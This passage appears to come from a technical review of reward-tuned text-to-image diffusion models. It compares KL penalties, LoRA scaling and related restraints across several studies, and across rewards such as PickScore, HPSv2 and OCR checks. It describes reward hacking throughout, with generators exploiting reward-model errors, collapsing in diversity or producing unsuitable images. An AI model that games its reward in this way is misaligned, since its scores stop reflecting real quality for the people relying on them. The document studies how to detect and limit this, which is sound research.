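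The comparison also favours the penalised models. Shekhar and Zhang describe their penalty strengths as optimal, so they must have tried several and kept the best. They mention no similar search for the unpenalised models, for example over when to stop training. Those models were on average no better than the untuned generator on PickScore (21.178 against 21.181), which suggests they had trained too long. Stopping the unpenalised runs at their best point would have made the comparison fairer, and might have narrowed their range too.

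A developer who adds a penalty to depend less on the choice of reward must also choose which penalty to use, and that choice can matter nearly as much. When the reward was fixed, the ImageReward score varied across the four penalties by 0.053 with the aesthetic predictor, 0.082 with PickScore, 0.153 with HPSv2 and 0.219 with CLIPScore. When the penalty was fixed, the score varied across the rewards by between 0.166 and 0.317.

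The difference is visible in the images. In a separate run on 45 animal prompts, Shekhar and Zhang tuned the generator on the aesthetic predictor and found that each penalty produced its own style, all of which the predictor scored highly. Among models that had overfitted to the reward, those trained without a penalty produced noisy, incoherent images, while those trained with one still produced recognisable animals but poor backgrounds.

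RLCM, an earlier method and one of the study's baselines, tunes consistency models with a policy gradient. It has no penalty like ROCM's, yet its PickScore range across rewards was only 0.034, narrower than that of any ROCM model. Its average PickScore also rose less over the untuned generator, by 0.20 compared with 0.46 for ROCM with the Hellinger penalty. So a method without a penalty can depend little on the choice of reward if it optimises the reward less effectively.

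Two of the other three baselines, DDPO and DPOK, are policy-gradient methods for diffusion models, but only DPOK has a KL penalty. They also differ in other details, so comparing them is only a rough test of the penalty.

| Judge | Untuned score | DDPO, range | DPOK, range | DPOK, lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.258 | 0.164 | 0.354 to 0.518 |
| PickScore | 21.590 | 0.262 | 0.225 | 21.243 to 21.468 |
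| Aesthetic score | 6.246 | 0.193 | 0.063 | 5.933 to 5.996 |
| HPSv2 | 0.282 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.281 to 0.288 |

DPOK's ranges were narrower on three of these judges and equal on the fourth. But with every reward, the DPOK-tuned model scored below the untuned one on PickScore and on the aesthetic score. The range shrank most on the aesthetic score, where the tuned models scored close together because all of their scores had fallen by about the same amount.

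### People's preferences and the strength of the penalty

Shekhar and Zhang also asked ten participants to compare 300 pairs of images. In each pair, one image came from the best ROCM model for a given reward and the other from an RLCM model tuned on the same reward. A third of the prompts came from the PartiPrompts test set and the rest from the HPSv2 benchmark. With all four rewards, participants preferred ROCM's images overall and for visual appeal. ROCM's lead on matching the prompt was smaller, and it was close to zero with the aesthetic predictor.

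ROCM outperformed RLCM under each of four rewards. The study does not isolate the penalty's effect, because it included no unpenalised ROCM model and no untuned model. The results also do not show how much ROCM's performance varies from one reward to another, because the model trained on each reward was compared with a different opponent.

A further experiment varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, and trained each model for 10,000 iterations. At large β, the reward model's predictions closely matched people's actual preferences. As β shrank, predicted and actual preference both rose, but predicted preference rose faster. Actual preference peaked at β = 10⁻⁴ and then fell, while predicted preference kept rising. This is reward hacking, and a penalty prevents it only above a certain strength.

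The main KL runs used β = 10⁻⁴, so the grid shows the KL penalty at its best. The paper lists one β for each penalty, not one for each reward, although the rewards have very different scales. At this β, the limit derived earlier (reward gain divided by β) would allow a divergence of up to 4,000 for a gain of 0.4 on PickScore, but only 200 for a gain of 0.02 on HPSv2. If Shekhar and Zhang did not rescale the scores, these unequal limits could explain part of the remaining difference between rewards.

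*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty clearly preserves diversity but lowers preference scores and prompt match by an amount that depends heavily on the penalty's strength. The paper's own algorithm needs a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO to reach its best trade-off. The paper compares the looks that different rewards produce after 200 epochs of tuning, but only without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have made them more alike.

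*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a less favourable result for Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. In tests on PickScore and a text-reading reward, a large penalty held back learning and a small one failed to prevent reward hacking. The paper proposes a rival method, so its researchers had less reason to search for the best penalty weight, β. Passaro and colleagues report their KL-penalised baseline at β = 3 for the object-checking reward GenEval and at β = 5 for a text-reading reward. If developers have to choose β again for every reward, the choice of reward still matters even with the penalty.

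Restraint can also be applied without tuning any weights. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) optimises the latent input of each image on one of four preference rewards and scores the result on the other three. Its baselines were run at several strengths of regularisation and never matched the trade-off of its own method, whichever reward was optimised. This is some evidence that stronger regularisation of the usual kind doesn't remove differences between rewards, but the method optimises one image at a time, so the finding may not carry over to a tuned generator.

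### A method described as reward-agnostic

Fan and colleagues, who derived the Wasserstein bound, make the broader claim that their method, ORW-CFM-W2, is reward-agnostic. It combines reward-weighted regression on fresh samples with the velocity penalty described earlier, with strength α.

They measured Stable Diffusion 3, tuned to raise the CLIP score of its images. Their ablation uses a single unusual prompt, "a cat in the sky". They calculated diversity as the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of pairs of images, and averaged all scores over 64 samples. They also added the penalty to RAFT and ReFT, two other methods that train a generator on its own high-scoring images.

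| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | CLIP score, penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The untuned model scored 28.69 on CLIP and 4.78 on diversity. Tuning with ORW-CFM lowered diversity by 1.31 points without the penalty and by 0.57 with it. The penalised model still scored 6.77 points higher on CLIP than the untuned model, so it had learned from the reward. The penalty helped all three methods, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one algorithm.

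The penalised runs' higher CLIP score is odd, because CLIP was the reward. If both kinds of run had reached their ideal solutions, the penalty could not have raised the reward, since unpenalised runs maximise reward alone. Either the unpenalised runs stopped short of their ideal solution, perhaps because they collapsed early onto one mediocre kind of picture, or the difference is due to chance. In the same paper's experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, the penalty behaved as theory predicts. The reward favoured images that compress well, and as α rose from 0 to 1, the final reward fell and the tuned model stayed closer to the reference.

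None of these measurements involves a second reward on the same generator. The claim about different rewards is based on another experiment, in which Fan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on HPSv2, PickScore and Alpha-CLIP, a variant of CLIP. They used one prompt, "a train on top of a surfboard", and present the results as pictures. They report that all three rewards produced trains correctly placed on surfboards, with varied trains, boards and waves.

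The paper gives no scores for these pictures, so nobody can compute a range across rewards. It also describes no models trained on the same three rewards without the penalty. Its unpenalised control belongs to the other experiment, with the CLIP reward and the cat. The pictures therefore can't show whether the penalty made the three results similar. The rewards might have produced similar pictures of trains without it, especially since all three are built on CLIP-type networks and the prompt makes it fairly clear what the picture should contain.

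Unless Fan and colleagues rescaled the rewards or changed their stated settings, the rewards also had very unequal influence on training. They report using α = 1 and τ = 0.1 for all their Stable Diffusion 3 experiments unless they specify otherwise, and they weight each training image by exp(τ · r), where r is the image's reward. If two images' raw CLIP scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring image gets 1.65 times the weight of the other. If their HPSv2 scores differ by 0.1, which is a large gap on the published scale, the higher-scoring image gets only 1.01 times the weight, so the generator would learn almost nothing from HPSv2.

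They also note that a developer can raise α to keep the tuned model closer to the reference model. This is sensible advice, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a developer who gets bad pictures from one reward can raise α until the pictures look acceptable. At a high enough α, the tuned model produces nearly the same pictures as the reference model, whatever the reward.

ORW-CFM-W2 is "reward-agnostic" in the sense that the algorithm accepts any reward without modification, as does reward-weighted regression in general. The term can also mean that the result hardly depends on which reward the developer chooses, but the paper does not measure this. Fan and colleagues do not seem to believe it. In the same discussion, they write that the reward model is very important to the success of tuning and that how to select the best one needs further study.

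### Two rewards and a weak KL penalty

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned two generators on PickScore and on HPSv2, keeping each generator's settings the same for both rewards. Their baseline was GRPO, a policy gradient method that standardises rewards within each prompt's group of images. They compared it with GRPO plus a KL penalty (β = 0.001), several other methods, and their own method, DRIFT.

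DRIFT uses three techniques meant to preserve diversity. It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on those whose rewards are closest together, which removes extreme outliers. It adds noise to the prompt's numerical representation during training. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group. None of these techniques pulls the generator towards the reference model, so comparing GRPO with and without KL is a cleaner test of conservative training.

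Liu and colleagues doubt that the KL penalty alone can preserve diversity. Training computes the penalty only on images that the current generator makes. Once the generator stops making some kind of image, that kind drops out of the calculation, and nothing in the batch pushes the generator to make it again.

The table shows the larger evaluation, with 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DreamSim diversity measures how much images from the same prompt differ in appearance, using a network trained on people's judgements of similarity. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of a tuned model's images with those of the untuned model's images, and is zero if the two match. GARDO and DiverseGRPO are other methods that use KL penalties. GARDO applies the penalty selectively, and DiverseGRPO applies it most strongly in the early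 stages.

| Generator and method | Diversity, PickScore | Diversity, HPSv2 | FID, PickScore | FID, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, untuned | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0 | 0 |
| SD 1.5, GRPO | 0.414 | 0.432 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| SD 1.5, GRPO with KL | 0.472 | 0.483 | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| SD 1.5, GARDO | 0.467 | 0.527 | 24.1 | 20.2 |
| SD 1.5, DiverseGRPO | 0.513 | 0.536 | 20.9 | 15.8 |
| SD 1.5, DRIFT | 0.627 | 0.643 | 22.1 | 18.8 |
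| SD 3.5 Medium, untuned | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0 | 0 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, GRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 47.3 | 54.7 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, GRPO with KL | 0.394 | 0.373 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, GARDO | 0.449 | 0.404 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO | 0.433 | 0.406 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, DRIFT | 0.459 | 0.440 | 36.3 | 44.5 |

Adding KL to GRPO narrowed the FID gap between the two rewards from 3.7 to 1.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 7.4 to 5.5 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These reductions are about 1.1 and 1.8 times their uncertainty, based on the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report, so neither is conclusive. With KL, the diversity gap shrank on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but grew on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GARDO and DiverseGRPO had wider diversity gaps than plain GRPO on both generators.

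The penalty was also weak. It recovered only about a sixth of the diversity that GRPO had lost on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about a tenth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A stronger penalty might have made the models differ less from one reward to another, but with a loss of reward that the study did not measure.

On each generator, the same reward did more damage under all five methods. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuning on PickScore reduced diversity more and moved the images further from the reference than tuning on HPSv2. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 did more damage. The prompts also differed between the generators, so the generator may not be the only cause of the reversal.

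DRIFT's advantage in diversity over GRPO with KL was about the same with PickScore as with HPSv2. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its DreamSim diversity was 33% higher with either reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it was 17% higher with PickScore and 18% higher with HPSv2. DRIFT trains on DreamSim, so this measure favours it, but the bias should be similar for both rewards.

In a smaller evaluation with 40 prompts, DRIFT's average advantage in diversity over the other tuning methods was larger with PickScore than with HPSv2 in seven of eight comparisons. With the larger prompt sets, it was larger with HPSv2 in six of the eight. The apparent dependence on the reward thus reversed when only the number and choice of test prompts changed.

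It is unclear whether the penalised models made better images than the reference model. Their training rewards rose a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GRPO and KL went from 0.30 to 0.67 on PickScore and from 0.28 to 0.65 on HPSv2. But Liu and colleagues measured quality only with the reward each model was trained on, and reward hacking would also raise those scores. They also warn that the unsuitable material in PickScore's training data may make a generator tuned on PickScore more likely to produce such images from harmless prompts. They did not measure this, and none of the scores in their tables would show it.

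## Do penalised models score better with judges they were not trained on?

Tuning transfers to an independent judge if it raises the judge's score as well as the training reward. Testing this takes only one training reward and one judge, but measuring reward sensitivity takes several training rewards. A training method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

A penalty can raise a generator's scores with a judge it was not trained on, yet make those scores depend more on the choice of reward. Suppose such a judge gives an untuned generator 50 points. Without a penalty, tuning on one reward brings the score to 52 and tuning on another brings it to 48. With a penalty, the scores are 60 and 54. Both are higher, but the range across rewards has grown from 4 points to 6. Shekhar and Zhang's KL penalty raised the average ImageReward score and slightly widened the range. A very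 strong penalty can remove both the range and the benefit of tuning.

The result also depends on how researchers match the models they compare. After the same number of training steps, a penalised model has usually moved less from the reference model. It may score higher with the judge only because it hasn't yet reached the point where the judge's score starts to fall. Comparing models at the same training reward removes this advantage, and the better method is then the one whose model gets the higher score from the judge. Comparing models at the same distance from the reference model shows which method raises the judge's score more for a given amount of change.

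### From HPSv2 to PickScore

In 2023, Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT could produce images that earned high rewards but looked worse to people. To measure this overfitting, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps and scored the results with PickScore. To reduce it, they tried scaling down the finished LoRA update, going back to earlier checkpoints, and adding a KL penalty. LoRA scaling reduced the overfitting most, but they published the comparison as a plot without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell by how much.

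Each method produced a series of models, from lightly to heavily restrained, so the methods can be compared at the same training reward. Scaling and early stopping need only one training run for the whole series, while each penalty strength needs its own run.

The KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last of the 50 sampling steps, when the image is nearly finished. The tuned weights act at every step, and the same paper reports that they must be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially. The penalty therefore missed most of the update's effect, whereas LoRA scaling shrinks the update at every step. A penalty computed over all the sampling steps might have done better.

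Even in runs without an explicit penalty, weight decay in the optimiser provided some restraint. It steadily pulls the LoRA matrices towards zero, and so pulls the generator towards the reference model. Clark and colleagues say that weight decay helped slightly but was not critical.

PickScore is also a weak judge of a model tuned on HPSv2, because the two share a backbone. They may also give high scores to the same kinds of image. Clark and colleagues tuned another model on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor together, and it sometimes made elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

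Without added restraint, much less of the gain carried over to a different reward than to different prompts. The next table shows HPSv2 scores on the HPSv2 benchmark. DRaFT-1 backpropagates through only the last sampling step. DRaFT-LV also makes two extra copies of each finished image with fresh noise and uses their gradients, which reduces the variance of the gradient and makes training about twice as fast.

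| Training reward and prompts | DRaFT-1 | DRaFT-LV |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.2695 | 0.2695 |
| HPSv2, with HPSv2's training prompts | 0.3467 | 0.3536 |
| HPSv2, with Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3332 | 0.3349 |
| PickScore | 0.2875 | 0.2870 |

Models tuned on HPSv2 with the other prompt set kept about 80% of the gain in HPSv2 score, while those tuned on PickScore achieved less than a quarter of it. DRaFT-LV was better at raising HPSv2 when trained on it directly, but had no advantage when trained on PickScore. Part of the missing gain was probably not a real improvement, since a model tuned on HPSv2 can also raise its score by exploiting HPSv2's errors.

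### An aesthetic reward and 45 animals

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, built the KL penalty into the training target instead of adding it as a separate term. They start from p*, the ideal solution to the penalised objective. Taking logarithms for two images a and b from the same prompt and subtracting removes the unknown constant Z:

log(p*(a)/p_ref(a)) − log(p*(b)/p_ref(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/β.

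If image a scores 6, image b scores 5 and β is 0.5, the left side should equal 2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sides across many pairs. The algorithm uses the probability of the whole chain of sampling steps instead of the probability of the finished image. It also limits how much the generator can change in each round of training.

To test the penalty, Deng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. They compared their method, PRDP, at several penalty strengths with DDPO, which has no KL penalty, and used HPSv2 and PickScore as judges. Both methods trained for 250 rounds with 512 scored images per round, so they had the same amount of training and access to the reward, but the resulting models differed in reward and in distance from the reference model.

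DDPO ended up making similar images for every animal. PRDP did the same at β = 0.1, though with a higher aesthetic score than DDPO. As β rose, the scores from HPSv2 and PickScore recovered. At β = 10, the aesthetic score was still well above the untuned generator's, and the pictures matched their prompts as well as before.

Comparing PRDP's own settings gives better evidence for the penalty than comparing PRDP with DDPO, because the two algorithms differ in more than the penalty. PRDP at β = 0.1 had a KL penalty and still collapsed, so the presence of a penalty is a poor guide to whether a model will score well with other judges.

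The penalty may have been much weaker in practice than its stated strength of β = 10 suggests. Under the formula, a one-point advantage in aesthetic score should multiply an image's probability relative to another image by only 1.1, which would hardly change the generator. But the published code averages the log-probability ratios over the 50 sampling steps, while the derivation adds them. If the experiment used this code, β = 10 acted like β = 0.2 in the formula, and a one-point advantage would multiply the relative probability by about 148.

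The judges suited this failure because they score each image against its prompt, so they can detect when the animal disappears. They use a different CLIP-type backbone from the aesthetic predictor, but they share it with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges would be. The models were tested on their training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

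In another experiment, Deng and colleagues tuned models on more than 100,000 prompts, using HPSv2 and PickScore as separate training rewards. On the training prompts, PRDP raised HPSv2 from 0.2685 to 0.3175, while DDPO lowered it to 0.2464. With so many prompts, DDPO saw each one only about five times and could not estimate its average reward reliably. That probably caused the drop, rather than the missing KL penalty. When Deng and colleagues removed the per-prompt averages from DDPO in the small experiment, training became unstable too. The large experiment also scored each model only with its own training reward, so it did not test whether gains transfer to other judges.

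### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that reward hacking is inevitable without regularisation. The core of the proof is that a generator's average reward cannot exceed the reward of the highest-scoring image, and reaches it only if the generator makes nothing but top-scoring images. If a prompt has a single top-scoring image, the generator with the highest average reward makes that image every time.

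The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution of images and that training finds the exact optimum. It also assumes that the objective is the average reward, with no penalty, and that the reward does not give its highest score to a broad range of images. A program that gives its highest score to every picture of four apples violates this last assumption, because a generator that makes many different pictures of four apples is also optimal.

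The theorem establishes a loss of diversity, which is different from reward hacking in the sense of falling quality. Even if a reward measured quality perfectly, the ideal generator would repeat one image, though it would be the best possible image. Clark and colleagues took collapse as a sign of deficient rewards, and Jena and colleagues reply that it comes from maximising average reward. Both can be right, because maximising average reward explains the repetition and the reward's errors explain why the repeated image may be bad.

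The proof also explains two earlier failures. The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, so the same image scores highest for every prompt, and DDPO's pictures of different animals did become similar. Clark and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor, but the images still became alike. This failed because, averaged over the random choices, the altered predictor is another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

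Without a penalty, the ideal generator is also very sensitive to the choice of reward. Two rewards that never differ by more than a thousandth of a point can have different top-scoring images. The two ideal generators would then have no image in common, even though either reward would score both images almost equally. The theorem does not apply with a KL penalty, because the ideal generator then only reweights the reference model's images.

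Although real training stops short of the optimum, Jena and colleagues saw a severe loss of diversity when they tuned LoRA weights using DRaFT without a penalty.

They also give LoRA scaling a theoretical basis. Near the tuned weights, they approximate the training loss as a bowl with its lowest point at those weights. They then add a penalty of strength α on the distance from the original weights, counting distance more heavily in directions where the loss curves steeply. The new lowest point is the original weights plus the LoRA update multiplied by

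s = 1/(1 + α).

Halving the update therefore corresponds to α = 1. Clark and colleagues used s = 0.75 for some of their sample images, which corresponds to α = 1/3. The argument holds only if the bowl shape extends back to the original weights, and a large update may lie well outside the region with that shape.

### Which restraint works best depends on the reward

Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, giving four combinations of generator and reward. For each combination, they trained models at eight KL penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50 and compared them with scaled versions of an unpenalised model. Each KL run took 32 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, so the eight runs for one combination took 256 hours.

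The best penalty strength differed greatly between the generators. SDXL made good images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and worked best at 0.1. A stronger penalty should keep a generator closer to its original state, so the breakdown suggests that the optimisation failed. It does not show that the ideal solution at that strength is bad.

Jena and colleagues then plotted each model's training reward against its diversity. They made 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the untuned model's images using several measures, including FID. FID rises when the images lose variety, but also when they all shift to a new style. To separate the two, they introduced a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the images spread along the main directions of variation in a neural network's features. If tuning moved every image's features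 by the same amount, FID would rise but the spectral distance would stay at zero.

These curves allow comparisons at equal reward or equal diversity, which is fairer than matching by training time. LoRA scaling tended to offer a better trade-off than the KL penalty for models tuned on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed better for those tuned on HPSv2. A developer who uses restraint to reduce dependence on the reward may therefore still need to choose the form of restraint according to the reward.

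The HPSv2 result also seems at odds with that of Clark and colleagues, who tuned on HPSv2 and preferred LoRA scaling. However, Clark and colleagues measured PickScore, while Jena and colleagues measured HPSv2 against diversity. Both studies probably underused the penalty. Jena and colleagues sum it over all sampling steps but compute gradients only through the last one, so the earlier terms do not directly influence training.

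With CLIP as the outside judge, the unpenalised models consistently scored below the untuned generators, even though their training rewards had risen. Both training rewards are built on CLIP, so shared errors would more likely have raised the CLIP score. The drop is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the images matched their prompts less well. Jena and colleagues noticed that tuned models drifted towards a cartoon-like look, which doesn't suit prompts that ask for a photo. Changing the strength of a given restraint made little difference to the CLIP score.

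### Restraining only the early steps

Jena and colleagues think KL penalties and LoRA scaling restrain the wrong part of the sampling process. The first steps largely determine the picture, including its layout and pose, and the last steps fill in detail. Diversity therefore depends mostly on the early steps, while the style that preference rewards favour depends more on the late ones. They illustrate this with a toy problem whose data form two narrow clusters, around +1 and −1. Sampling can reach either cluster from a very noisy starting point, but once most of the noise has gone, it ends up in the nearer one.

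Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), needs no further training. At every sampling step, it runs both the original model and the tuned one and mixes their predictions:

prediction = γ · original + (1 − γ) · tuned, with γ = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p.

Here t falls from T at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, and the original model's weight falls from 100% to 0. With p = 2, the setting used for the sample images, its weight is still 75% halfway through. A larger p keeps the weight high for longer. Users can adjust p for each image, but running two models roughly doubles the computation needed to generate it.

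AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either alternative on both generators tuned on PickScore, though its lead was smaller on those tuned on HPSv2. At equal diversity, it also scored higher on CLIP than LoRA scaling for general prompts and for three of four style categories, in all four combinations of generator and reward. It scored slightly lower on photo prompts, probably because it preserves more of the tuned model's cartoon-like style.

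Thirty-six participants cast more than 1,500 votes, each comparing nine images made with AIG to nine from the unrestrained DRaFT model. They preferred AIG for diversity and quality and saw no loss in how well the images matched the prompt. The preference held for both rewards and both generators, and giving every participant equal weight changed little. But the DRaFT model was used at full strength, so the two models differed in both reward score and distance from the original model. The votes favour AIG over unrestrained tuning, but they can't show that it beats a well-chosen KL penalty or a scaled update, because participants never saw either.

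AIG also relies on the assumption that every kind of picture the original model makes has a high-scoring version nearby. This is plausible when the reward mainly changes style. But if the original model has already placed three apples in a picture that needs four, changes in the late steps may not be able to add the fourth. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this limit and found no significant improvement in prompt matching.

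Jena and colleagues also noticed that generators tuned on PickScore made more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images than those tuned on HPSv2, even from harmless prompts, a difference that none of these scores would show. They give no counts and do not say whether any of the restraints reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues later warned of this risk but did not measure it.

### A penalty along the whole path

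In May 2025, *VARD* addressed the problem that the reward arrives only when the picture is complete. It first trains a value function, a neural network that takes a half-finished, noisy image and predicts the average reward of the pictures that could result from it. The generator then follows the gradient of this prediction at every step. Because the value function is differentiable, the original reward does not have to be.

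The KL penalty also acts at every step. The tuned and original models each sample the next image from the same noisy image, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two samples. The paper proves that the gradient of this difference equals 2σ² times the gradient of the step's KL divergence, where σ is the step's noise level. If σ is 0.5 at an early step and 0.1 at a later one, the later step's weight relative to the early step is 1/25 of what it would be under plain KL. Like AIG, VARD therefore constrains the early steps more than the late ones, though it never completely removes the constraint on the late steps. The printed objective has the sign of this penalty reversed, which would reward moving away from the original model, but the accompanying text makes the intended sign clear.

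Keeping the tuned generator close to the original also makes the value function's predictions more reliable, because the value function learns from pictures made by the original generator. VARD updates the value function during tuning, but a penalty reduces how much it has to relearn.

The paper argues that predicting an average protects against extreme rewards, because one overrated picture counts for little among the many that could follow from a noisy image. This should help with isolated errors, but it can't help with systematic ones. If a reward overrates vivid colours in every picture, the average is too high as well, and the value function will guide the generator towards vivid colours from the first step.

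*VARD* treats performance under other reward models and closeness to the original images as separate questions, which is sensible because a generator can stay close to its starting point without scoring well with a new judge. VARD uses both a value function and a penalty, and either could explain an advantage over an unpenalised policy gradient. Comparing VARD with and without the penalty, at the same training reward, would isolate the penalty's effect.

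## Do the findings hold for rewards that check text or objects?

A rule-based reward can correctly score the property it checks while the rest of the picture gets worse. For example, a spelling reward gives full marks to a shop sign that reads "OPEN" whether the photograph is sharp or blurred and noisy. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it is worse than the reference model by the true standard. Almost any reward that checks spelling or objects meets this definition, because very different generators can all earn full marks.

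### Why a weak penalty could be enough

Suppose the reward is 1 for an image that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. Under a KL penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every passing image, relative to every failing one, by the same factor, exp(1/β). If a share q of the reference model's images pass, the share that pass after tuning is

q · exp(1/β) / (q · exp(1/β) + 1 − q).

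At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a generator that passed 1% of the time should pass 99.6% of the time after tuning. The passing images keep their original proportions relative to each other. The ideal tuned generator is therefore almost exactly the reference model with its failures removed, and its images are as realistic and varied as the reference model's passing images.

A weak penalty lets a generator trained on a preference reward concentrate on the few highest-scoring images. When the reward is pass-or-fail, many images pass, so a generator trained with a weak penalty can score nearly full marks while the penalty still determines which passing images it makes. Without any penalty, the objective does not favour a sharp photograph over a noisy one if both pass.

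This suggests that two rule-based rewards should produce similar-looking pictures under a penalty, because each only removes failures from the same collection. But if the reference model draws ten apples correctly only in crude clip art, the tuned generator will make crude clip art too. The argument also assumes training reaches the ideal solution, and real training stops well short of it.

### Better spelling, worse pictures

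He and colleagues tested the penalty with Flow-GRPO, the policy-gradient method for flow models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR accuracy for 600 steps and, separately, on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They then generated images from the 200 varied prompts in DrawBench and scored them with judges not used in either run. They measured diversity with features from DINOv3, an image-recognition network, and apparently multiplied the result by 100.

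The penalised runs did not divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the table compares them with unpenalised runs that also left out this step.

| Measure | Untuned | OCR, no penalty | OCR, β = 0.01 | GenEval, no penalty | GenEval, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.88 | 5.08 | 4.91 | 5.15 |
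| PickScore | 22.40 | 22.05 | 22.45 | 22.06 | 22.50 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| CLIPScore (× 100) | 28.2 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.32 | 9.89 | 6.91 | 10.17 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 19.37 | 21.32 | 15.91 | 21.73 |

Without a penalty, the generator got better at spelling but worse at placing objects, and its scores fell on all five judges, from the aesthetic score to HPSv3. Tuning on GenEval lowered the HPSv3 score and diversity the most. With the penalty, both tuned versions scored higher than the untuned model on all five judges, and diversity stayed close to its original level.

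The same table gives a small test of how much the choice of reward matters. With the penalty, the gap between the OCR version and the GenEval version shrank from 1.41 to 0.28 on HPSv3, from 0.11 to 0.07 on ImageReward, from 0.5 to 0.1 on CLIPScore and from 3.46 to 0.41 on diversity. It grew on the aesthetic score and PickScore, but only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.01 to 0.05. So the penalty made the two rewards' side effects more alike while the pictures improved.

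The evidence is still thin, as it covers only two rewards with no repeated runs. Each reward also had its own training prompts, and the GenEval runs lasted more than three times as long as the others, which gave the unpenalised GenEval run more time to deteriorate. Part of the narrowing may reflect less training, since the penalised runs reached lower scores on the rewards they were trained on.

That shortfall differed between the rewards at the same β. The penalised OCR run achieved 82% of the unpenalised run's gain in spelling, while the penalised GenEval run achieved 58% of the gain in GenEval. At β = 0.01, the formula for a pass-or-fail reward predicts nearly perfect scores on both. The penalty therefore seems to have slowed learning, more so for GenEval, rather than capped the scores at the levels the runs reached.

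In the unpenalised runs, leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised HPSv3 slightly, from 8.11 to 8.32 with the OCR reward and from 6.73 to 6.91 with GenEval. He and colleagues attribute the gain to no longer amplifying noise when images score nearly the same.

### Penalising one image in ten

He et al. object that the ordinary penalty slows learning for no benefit because it acts on every image, including those the reward scores correctly. They also object that it ties the generator to a reference model that is often poor at the task. If two images earn the same reward, the ideal solution still favours the one the reference model makes more often, which they consider a defect. For a spelling reward, though, this preference keeps the pictures realistic.

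They tested the second objection with a counting task. They trained the generator on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten or eleven, which the untuned model almost never drew correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
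| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly limited the generator. The weaker one greatly reduced accuracy on the training task but barely reduced it on the new counts, so it did not stop the generator from learning something the reference model could hardly do. If a right count scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal solution should count almost perfectly even at β = 0.04, because it multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct picture by exp(25), or about 72 billion. The results therefore support the complaint about slow learning better than the one about a weak reference.

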